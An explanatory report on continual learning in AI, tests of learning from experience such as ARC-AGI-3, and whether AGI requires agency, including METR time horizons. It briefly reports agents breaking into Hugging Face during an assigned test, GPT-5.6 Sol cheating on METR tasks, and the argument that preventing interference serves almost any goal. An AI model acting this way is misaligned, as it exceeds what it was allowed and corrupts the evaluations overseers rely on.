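A developer could instead put what the model learned into its weights. A worker needs only the few important lessons from a session, but training the model on the transcript would mostly teach it to reproduce the transcript. One research system, SEAL, therefore has the model write its own training material. One of SEAL's developers compared this material to a "study sheet" in an interview with MIT News. The model also chooses settings such as how fast to learn from the material.

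On-policy self-distillation dispenses with the study sheet. It trains the model without the session's context to behave like the model with it:

1. The model works with a user for some time and learns what it can in context. With that context in its window, it becomes the teacher.
2. The same model without the context, the student, attempts a task from the job.
3. At each token of the student's attempt, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the possible next tokens.
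4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

When deciding how to handle the client whose invoices need a second signature, the student might assign a 2% probability to asking for the signature, while the teacher assigns 95%. Training raises that probability until the student asks without having the rule in its context window. No one has to build a verifier, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. Patel expects the updates to be as narrowly targeted as those of reinforcement learning.

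One weakness is that an early mistake spoils the rest of the student's attempt, because the teacher would never have reached that situation and its feedback from then on is of little use. Patel thinks a developer could fix this by having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards. A deeper limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher learned in context, so if a month of corrections didn't give the teacher an editor's judgment, the student won't gain it from the teacher.

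Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive to run, because companies save money by sending many users' requests through the same weights. A cheaper option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. According to Transformer, each set takes no more memory than a short phone video, but LoRA works better for small adjustments than for large changes in skill.

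Google researchers have tried building the updates into the model. Their Titans design includes a small memory network that changes its own weights when the input is surprising. Its successor, Hope, has parts that change at different speeds, so the fast ones can absorb new information while the slow ones retain the old. In the reported experiments, the largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest model using a version of Hope had 8 billion, far fewer than a frontier model has. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Hope was probably just forgetting a little less, and that people still had to give such systems neatly prepared data.

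A model that changes every day is harder to test. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that safety tests might no longer be valid if a model kept learning after it was tested. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) extends the concern to alignment, because many of the methods developers use to shape a model's behaviour assume a fixed model.

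Forecasts of when these problems will be solved vary widely. In 2025 Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave the same odds for the end of 2028 because he expects AI to speed up AI research. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By 2026 Patel was describing how continual learning might work at the end of 2027, with a model working with someone for a week, getting approval, and distilling what it learned into the base model.

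### Rehearsal in simulations

A model could also practise between sessions, which Patel calls "dreaming". The model would write a simulation of the work it had seen, try different approaches in it and update its weights to favour whatever succeeded. A week of real work could then provide thousands of practice attempts. EfficientZero, the game-playing program, gets much of its efficiency this way.

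Patel describes dreaming as much more speculative than distillation, mainly because an office is far harder to simulate than a game. A model that has seen one client lose patience over a late payment has to guess how that client would have reacted to a phone call, and practice will reinforce the guess even if it is wrong. The model also has to judge its own attempts, and its judgments must stay reliable when it is trained on them. Greenblatt lists this kind of self-assessment and sample efficiency as two things that current AIs do worse than people.

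Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, scorns simulations that people write for models. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world, and that no synthetic data could tell him what the investors interviewing him were thinking. His former student Khurram Javed thinks better of simulators that an agent builds from its own experience, because the agent can correct them when they are wrong. But an agent that rehearses in such a simulator still needs continual learning to correct it.

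### A model that edited its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model change its weights without any training. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its own graded answers to 256 practice math problems. The model could inspect its weights, write code to alter them, and make 20 requests to run itself, for example to compare its edited and original versions on the same problems. The software blocked every standard method of training. The researchers tested an edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it.

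They ran eight sessions and tested the submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The original model got 57.2% of the answers right.

| Session | What the model did | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a setting that controls how fast earlier text fades, in 7 layers | +0.5 points, possibly chance |
| 2 | Altered layer 63 along a direction that separated finished from unfinished answers | +4.0 points |
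| 3, 4 and 7 | Rejected every edit it tried | None |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew its edit after the reserved test | None |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as in session 1, by less, in all 48 layers that have it | +6.6 points |

Each of the eight sessions began with the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, though the paper presents the results as a model that only gets better. If session 8 had come first, the same procedure would have shown accuracy falling. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can add a second improvement without losing the first.

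The improvement also seems to have come largely from finishing more answers, not from new mathematical knowledge. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of answers, compared with 26.1% for the version from session 8. The sessions also depended on graded practice answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work where nobody can check the results. Smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit, the 4-billion version made harmful edits but withdrew them, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

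In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with noise, and the copy then solved no problems. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but also altered 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. With only the change to the damaged matrix, it would have solved 55.0%.

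Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, thought the paper might one day count as a major turning point. The paper shows that a model can diagnose a fault in itself and make a lasting repair. To learn a job, a model would have to do this repeatedly, drawing lessons from experience that no one had graded.

### Starting again with a different algorithm

Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. On this view, an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation. No amount of training before release can be enough, because the agent has to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in.

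Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". The first part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size, which determines how far one example can move it. This could help the invoice model, whose "foreign" and "large" weights were both 2 after the first task. Suppose it also had a weight for small invoices, still at 0. Ordinary training on small foreign invoices would split the correction equally, lowering "foreign" to 1.5 and "small" to −0.5. The prediction for large foreign invoices would then fall from 4 days to 3.5. If "foreign" had a tiny step size, almost all the correction would go to "small", which would end up near −1, and the predictions for both small and large foreign invoices would be right.

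The algorithm has to learn the step sizes as it goes. It also needs a supply of useful features, such as a detector for small invoices. Sutton's method for this, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights to the network, and further training shows which of them help. Ordinary training uses random weights only at the start, and he says the variety they provide eventually runs out.

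Javed doesn't think a developer could apply these methods to a finished language model, because the model has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge, so Oak Lab would train a new one from scratch. He accepts that Cursor Tab learns continually, but it updates one shared model from a large batch of users' data. He wants to teach his own version something specific without competing with 100,000 other people. The long-term goal is a trillion-weight system that runs on 20 watts, which he says is impossible with current technology but might be feasible in five to ten years.

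He also expects results to get worse before they get better, and says this is why large companies won't try this. Another possible reason is that they can get enough of the benefit without starting again, if model size, pretraining and standard settings already reduce forgetting, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports. Oak Lab's approach will look much more attractive if those companies can't make a large model learn from a single user's stream of experience.

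### Building it from existing parts

Lambert thinks companies can achieve continual learning without a new algorithm or changes to a model's weights. In his 2025 reply to Patel, he called it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that AI developers needn't copy human learning, just as aircraft designers stopped trying to build a bird. A model with enough computing power and the right records of someone's work would look as if it were learning continually. He expected better management of context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. He allowed that this might not produce what other people call superintelligence.

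Readers of *Prosaic Continual Learning* argued about how far such a system could go. One commenter said that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window, but can't learn to play like the best humans from a similar number of games. He thought that becoming fluent in a new specialised theory at work is more like learning to play well than learning the rules. Another said that relying on notes is like being a goldfish, since experts have absorbed their subject and don't need to look it up.

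The post's author replied that Claude can already play a made-up game after reading the rules, though with mistakes. If it wrote down why it made those mistakes, a fresh copy given the notes would play better, and the process could be repeated. He also suggested that people depend on long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, and that a system that could hold a million might not need it.

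Notes would plausibly improve the second game, but this doesn't show that the tenth set of notes would still help. On the other hand, playing like the best humans is a very high standard, and most jobs require only competence. A fairer test would give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for several months, let the model take notes freely, and compare how much each improved.

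## What tests of learning from experience have found

The tests published in 2026 last hours or days rather than months, and most don't include people. A short test can still show whether a system learns from experience, but only if it separates learning from the other things that raise a score.

### What a valid test needs

Tests of learning from experience should use tasks that depend on something the system couldn't have learned in training. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, note that an agent that improves on a familiar task may only be recalling what it already knew. They therefore wrote 20 text games with unlikely hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, and working hard does not.

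A test should also measure sample efficiency, which testers can do by counting actions, wrong answers or requests for examples.

Rising scores aren't enough, because the later tasks may simply be easier. To rule this out, a tester can run the same system on the same tasks again and wipe its memory before each one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two runs the gain, and express it as a share of the room for improvement:

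normalised gain = (average with experience − average from a fresh start) ÷ (maximum − average from a fresh start)

If an agent averages 40 points out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience, its normalised gain is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

The tester also has to retest earlier skills, because a system that forgets each skill while learning the next could otherwise look like a good learner. The retest should preferably use new examples, so that the system can't pass by recalling stored answers.

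### Discovering the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3 grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The player sees a grid and has a few actions, but gets no instructions. It has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and people solved all of them. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

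The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with that baseline, so a slow win earns less than a quick one. A score of 100% is also well above the average for human testers, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates was 48% on the public games.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives Astra's results on a separate, semi-private set of games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and requires the model to write down any information it will need later. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

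| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, therefore come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the change of harness added about 36 points.

The harness also made a large difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own. According to OpenAI, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. With both settings changed, it used about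 a sixth as many output tokens. The lost reasoning may also explain why effort affected Astra's results so much in the Standard harness and so little in the other, since much of the extra thinking probably went into reconstructing what Astra had already worked out.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after an AI could finish the games. This is good evidence that a model doesn't always need more experience than a person to learn something unfamiliar. But the count excludes the computing between actions. That run cost $17,332 for the whole set, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

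ARC Prize does not treat a full score as proof of AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The score also measures only how well Astra learns within a game. The frozen expert could get full marks, because the test does not check whether playing one game makes a system better at the next, or whether it could still play the first game a week later.

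Li and colleagues let agents play each of their games five or ten times. Between early and late attempts, Astra improved by 23.8 points on a scale of about 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 by 23.0. The improvement came from experience, because Opus 5's scores rose by 9 to 12 points with four of the five memory methods but fell by 5.1 when it kept no memory between attempts.

The best human player in each game reached an average peak of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for Astra. This comparison favours people because it uses the highest score among 21 to 30 students but the average of three trials for each agent. The top five students in each game averaged 75.1.

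Some agents learned which actions had worked but not the rules that made them work. When Li and colleagues changed the characters and layouts but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.90 points to 2.23, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Weaker agents sometimes kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

### From one task to the next

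Asawa and colleagues built six series of related tasks, ranging from sales forecasting to poker. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

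They tested 12 systems, including these:

| How the system remembers | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
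| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Keeping the full history worked better than the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model. These results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The gains were uneven. Claude Code's gain was 65.1% on sales forecasting, while the top-ranked system learned almost nothing from the poker, programming and epidemiology tasks. These models are now several versions old, so the figures don't show the limit of current systems.

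*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses tasks that are closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes the team lacks, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, support a security review and write a notice for customers.

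The exam tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could keep notes from one ladder to the next. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of assignments when allowed one submission each, and 47.7% when allowed feedback and a second submission after a failure. With the second submission allowed, it completed 28 ladders, or 23.3% of the total.

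The 47.7% pass rate includes, as failures, all the assignments that the agent never reached. The pass rates at each level imply that it reached 378 of the 600 assignments and passed 286 of those, or 76%. Passing was also difficult because a submission had to meet all of about 27 criteria. An AI grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual criteria, but with so many criteria, even rare grading errors could cause good work to fail.

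It is hard to tell how much of this was learning. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the value of retained knowledge would require a run from a fresh start, but it doesn't include one. The second submission raised the median combination's score by 5.3 points, but that gain combines the effects of feedback and another try, and is at most evidence of learning within an assignment. The results do show how much the harness matters. With the same six models and two submissions, Hermes-Agent averaged 28.2% and OpenClaw 16.8%.

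Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, did compare experienced agents with fresh ones. Five agents worked through short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding an equation that fits some data, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files throughout, and another started every problem from scratch. The table shows the experienced copy's advantage on a 100-point scale:

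| Agent | Search efficiency | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Search efficiency is an agent's best score so far, averaged over the time allowed and counted as zero until the agent has a working solution. Finding a working solution early therefore makes a large difference. An agent that reaches 80 points after 3 minutes and stays there averages 72 over half an hour. If it takes 12 minutes, it averages 48. With its history, Kimi K3 had a working solution 9.2 minutes sooner, which could account for nearly all of its gain. After Qin and colleagues removed the effects of the first solution's timing and quality, no agent had an advantage from its history.

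The experienced agents' average lead over the fresh agents shrank from 24.0 points a quarter of the way through each problem to 1.2 at the deadline. An employer who pays by the hour would still value a quick start, but most of the agents didn't become better researchers. The three smallest efficiency gains are also uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol's gain varied by up to 7.14 points between repeats.

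Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of notes matters. In a separate forecasting experiment, four agents received notes from earlier problems in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Three agents produced better first solutions with the relevant notes than with the unrelated ones, but they searched less efficiently. Final results changed little or got worse.

Notes can be more useful if something checks them. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes KEEL, a system that uses a verifier's results to decide which lessons to keep and hides those that later results contradict. On 166 tasks in 20 families of related work, KEEL raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 44.0% to 65.7%, at about four times the cost per task, but lowered the weaker Haiku 4.5's rate from 37.3% to 28.9%. KEEL depends on the verifier, so the result may not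 extend to work that can't be checked automatically.

### Remembering puzzles and getting better at them

An agent can do well when a task recurs without getting better at new tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures these two abilities separately, using grid puzzles from the first ARC test. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. An agent works on 200 grids that follow 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, sometimes after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the agent can't reuse an earlier answer.

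The agent can ask for a worked example or submit an answer. Every example and every wrong answer costs 1 point, and failing the puzzle costs 16. An agent that succeeds after three examples and one wrong answer therefore pays 4. At the end, Lenton and colleagues stop all learning and give the agent 100 new grids with the familiar rules and 100 puzzles with new rules. The table shows how much less it spent than the same agent without memory:

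| Method | Model | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple store of past examples | GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | −2% |
| Simple store of past examples | Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | −1% |
| Harness with the model's own notes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 25% | 0% |
| Harness with the model's own notes | Qwen3.5-9B | −1% | −1% |
| Harness with expert instructions | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7%, possibly chance |
| Training the weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

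The simple store only shows the agent the examples it has already obtained, yet it saved more than the harness did with either model. The harness fell short partly because of how notes were stored and retrieved. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness displayed only six notes at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was known, so GLM saw the right note on only 40 of 154 occasions. In the same harness, GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, never marked its notes for use in later sessions.

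GLM did much better when people told it to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples and save it. But no harness measurably improved performance on new rules, even though the familiar and new puzzles share basic operations that an agent could in principle have saved and combined in new ways.

Training the weights did help with new rules. Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness before training and 47 to 52 after it. Some of that improvement came from learning to use the harness, since untrained Qwen solved 31 in a simpler set-up, but the scores after training were high enough to show that it also got better at the puzzles themselves. But Qwen learned by imitating GLM, a stronger model that had the expert instructions. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, without success. Their experiment shows that weights can hold a general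 skill that the notes didn't provide, but not that a model can acquire it from its own experience. They also used only the easiest ARC puzzles and, for most runs, fairly small models.

### Keeping earlier skills

A model with fixed weights can still lose a skill when new instructions replace old ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, found this with agents that used Gemini 3.6 Flash. In one series, the agents first had to ask users for missing information, then handle requests that were already complete, where unnecessary questions counted against them.

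One method, GEPA, which rewrites a shared set of instructions, gained 15.5 points on the first kind of request, then lost 13.0 of them while learning the second. ReasoningBank, which stores separate memories and retrieves the most similar one, gained 12.5 points and lost 8.0. Both kinds of request used the same tools, so similarity didn't reliably indicate which memory applied. A third method, Meta-Harness, which accepts a change only after testing it, kept its gain on the first kind but did 2.0 points worse than the original agent on the second. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports similar losses in coding agents that rewrite their harness.

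Measuring retention this way requires repeated tests of the same skill. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested an agent on one problem while it worked on 100 others. In one condition, most of the others were programming problems likely to interfere with the repeated one. The figures for an agent called HippoRAG-v2 imply that five helpful tasks at the start raised its score on the repeated problem by about 17 points. Over the rest of the series, its average was only 7 points above its starting score, so it lost more than half of that gain. This was still the best result of the eight agents in this condition.

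Asawa and colleagues measured retention less directly, by looking at the gain on the first task after each change in the environment. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on that task, so its learning came mostly from repeated exposure to the same conditions. This test measures what carries over to a changed environment, which isn't quite the same as whether the model keeps the old skill.

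### Whether memory files count as the system's own learning

The Provider Adapter, the harness Astra used to score 99.9%, didn't tell Astra anything about the games. It preserved Astra's own reasoning between moves, just as the human players remembered their thoughts. The title of The Next Web's article nonetheless credits the score to the harness rather than the model. The Provider Adapter is the fairer harness for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different developers, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. ARC Prize will now publish both scores.

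Credit is harder to assign when people supply the method of learning. GLM's saving on familiar puzzles rose from 25% to 74% after experts told it what to write down and how to check what it wrote. The combined system remembered more, but the people who wrote the instructions deserve part of the credit. A system has the strongest claim to credit when the harness provides only general storage and the model decides what to keep.

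The skill also depends on the model's ability to use the files. When GLM followed the expert instructions and wrote notes for Qwen, the notes saved Qwen only about 1%. When Qwen received the instructions too, it saved 34%, still less than half of what GLM saved with its own notes.

An employer may not care where a system keeps its memory, and the simple store of examples shows that a system can remember old tasks without a sophisticated harness. But people who want a system to learn like an employee also expect experience with old problems to help with new ones. In the tests by Lenton and colleagues, only the model with retrained weights measurably improved on puzzles whose rules it had never seen.

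## Whether AGI requires agency

The testers chose the tasks in the tests of learning from experience, although in ARC-AGI-3 the agent had to work out what counted as winning. Some people think an AGI should also decide what to do. Agency means choosing and pursuing goals over time, including intermediate goals nobody spelled out, and adjusting to results.

### Four things the word covers

AI companies disagree about what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition covers models that direct their own processes and tool use. A program that finished a task by making the same three tool calls every time might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

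"Agency" can refer to at least four things, illustrated here with work in an accounts office:

| Kind of agency | Example | Do present agents show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting through tools | Opening the ledger and making a payment | Yes |
| Working long without supervision | Closing the month's accounts with nobody checking each step | Yes on well-specified tasks, much less reliably on ordinary work |
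| Setting intermediate goals | Looking for a missing receipt first, because the accounts won't balance without it | Yes, with uneven judgment |
| Having goals of one's own | Wanting to cut the firm's costs although nobody asked | Little sign of it |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing an intermediate goal, not a goal of their own. Nobody told them to break in, but doing so was a step toward completing the test OpenAI had assigned. Training may also give a model lasting tendencies, such as seeking high scores, but the model pursues nothing between tasks because it isn't running.

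### Why AGI might require agency

The argument for requiring agency is that human work includes deciding what to do, so a system that needs someone to specify each step can't match people. Hawkins (2025) uses research as an example in *Improving AGI Evaluation*. Filtering a list of papers takes little agency, and writing a new paper from a fixed set of references takes more. Heading a research group takes more still, because it requires finding the gap in the literature and conceiving the whole project.

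Hawkins gives two reasons for including autonomy. A system that needs micromanaging offers little economic advantage, and one that can't perform without human thought seems to be an incomplete mind. He also accepts that people's autonomy varies with their jobs. A call-centre worker who reads from a script decides very little at work, but nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence, because she can plan a holiday or look for a better job. The requirement therefore has to be about what a system could do if it were allowed to act on its own.

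The forum post *Real AGI* connects agency with learning. It reserves the term for reasoning, reflective entities with autonomy and continuous learning, and includes "novel subgoals" under autonomy. It argues that people can think about anything with some success, and that thinking about a new subject requires learning about it. This learning "almost requires" autonomy because the learner has to find useful information. The qualifier "almost" is needed because a system could also learn from information that someone else collected.

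### A system that answers every question and never acts

Suppose a system answered every question correctly but took no other action. A person could ask it what to do next, follow its answer, report the result and ask again. If they didn't know what to ask, they could ask the system for the right questions. The person would supply the goal and the labour, and the system would do all the planning.

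A short program could take the person's place on any job done by computer. It would repeatedly send the system the question "What should I do next?" and execute the answers, roughly as the harness of a current agent does. If the answer-only system lacked general intelligence, those few lines of code would have to supply it, which is hard to believe.

However, this argument relies heavily on the assumption that the system can answer every question. Whether a client will accept a late payment, for example, may depend on something only the client knows. A realistic system would have to reply that someone should ask her, so it would need to recognise what it didn't know and plan how to find out. It would then have the main skill that *Real AGI* associates with autonomy, even if someone else contacted the client.

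Hawkins's economic reason still applies. If a job took 500 steps and the person spent a minute on each, it would take more than eight hours. The person could do a specialist's job, but the company would save little of their time. Hawkins's other reason doesn't apply, because the person contributes almost no thought beyond the original goal. The answer-only system therefore has a good claim to general intelligence, but it doesn't meet the "highly autonomous" requirement in OpenAI's charter.

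### Autonomy as a choice about deployment

Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability. Its autonomy scale runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still choose a lower one. For example, if a bank lets a model prepare payments but has an employee approve them, removing the approval step would give the model more autonomy without making it more intelligent.

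This is a good argument about permission to act, but it doesn't cover the ability to act well without supervision. If the bank removed the approval step and the model paid the wrong suppliers within an hour, that would show the model had lacked the ability as well as the permission. An AGI test can reasonably include that ability and still leave the bank to decide how much freedom to give the model.

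*Real AGI* includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, but it also gives a reason to withhold autonomy. Preventing interference is a useful intermediate goal for almost any task. A developer might therefore limit a system's freedom because the system is good at pursuing goals, and it would be strange if that decision stopped the system from being AGI.

The author expected autonomy and the other missing abilities to be fairly easy to add to language models. A commenter disagreed, writing that "agency is not sequence prediction + a few hacks". Current agents use tools and have succeeded on long tasks, which partly supports the author, but lasting learning has proved harder to add.

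### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement of AI performance on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

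*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The longest horizon belongs to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April, at about 17.4 hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 3.1 hours. For both figures to lie on the curve, *b* must be about 0.8, which gives these predictions:

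| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 17.4 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 34% |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, so the top row is only calculated from the formula. The bottom rows are doubtful too. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4 hours runs from 8.5 to 55.1, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. When METR expanded the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

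METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The horizon is still some evidence about sustained work, because METR excludes tasks that a team could easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem.

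METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of anyone's job. Its human testers are like new employees who don't know the project. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

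Past growth is also hard to interpret. In METR's current fit, the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

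Cheating can make the measurement almost useless. In June, METR (2026) reported that its horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours if it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with an interval that R&D World gives as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

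Companies' own data suggest much shorter horizons on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used Epoch AI's index of general capability to extrapolate METR's trend beyond what METR had measured, and estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible. Even so, a gap of more than thirty times is a strong reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of ordinary work that an agent can do unsupervised.

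### Degrees of autonomy

Time horizons don't show how much an agent decides for itself, because METR specifies each task clearly. Hawkins proposes varying the instructions instead. In his example, an agent processes documents under a job manual in which some rules conflict:

| Agency required | What the agent is told |
|---|---|
| Low | Process the documents, watch for conflicts between rules 7 and 42, and either ask for more information or refer the case to a manager |
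| Medium | Process the documents and watch for conflicts between rules 7 and 42 |
| High | Process the documents according to the manual |

Hawkins has proposed a test that varies how detailed an agent's instructions are, but gives no results from it. An agent that succeeds only with the most detailed instructions has shown that it can follow a procedure. With the shortest instructions, it has to notice the conflict and realise that it shouldn't decide the case alone. The employer supplies the job even at the highest level of the test.

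Lassiter and Bent survey measures of five properties: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. They describe a measure of tool use that gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with seven good uses, two misuses and one ignored tool would score (7 − 2 − 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.45. Another test marks an agent as correct when it makes no tool call on a task that doesn't need one. An agent could score well on both tests by following a supervisor's plan, so the tests measure little besides tool use.

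### Whether practice on checkable tasks can teach agency

Training a model against a verifier can teach it to plan, even if no one asks it to. The training makes every step of a passing attempt more likely, including steps where the model set an intermediate goal. If attempts that begin with a plan pass more often, the model will plan more. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its own work in this way.

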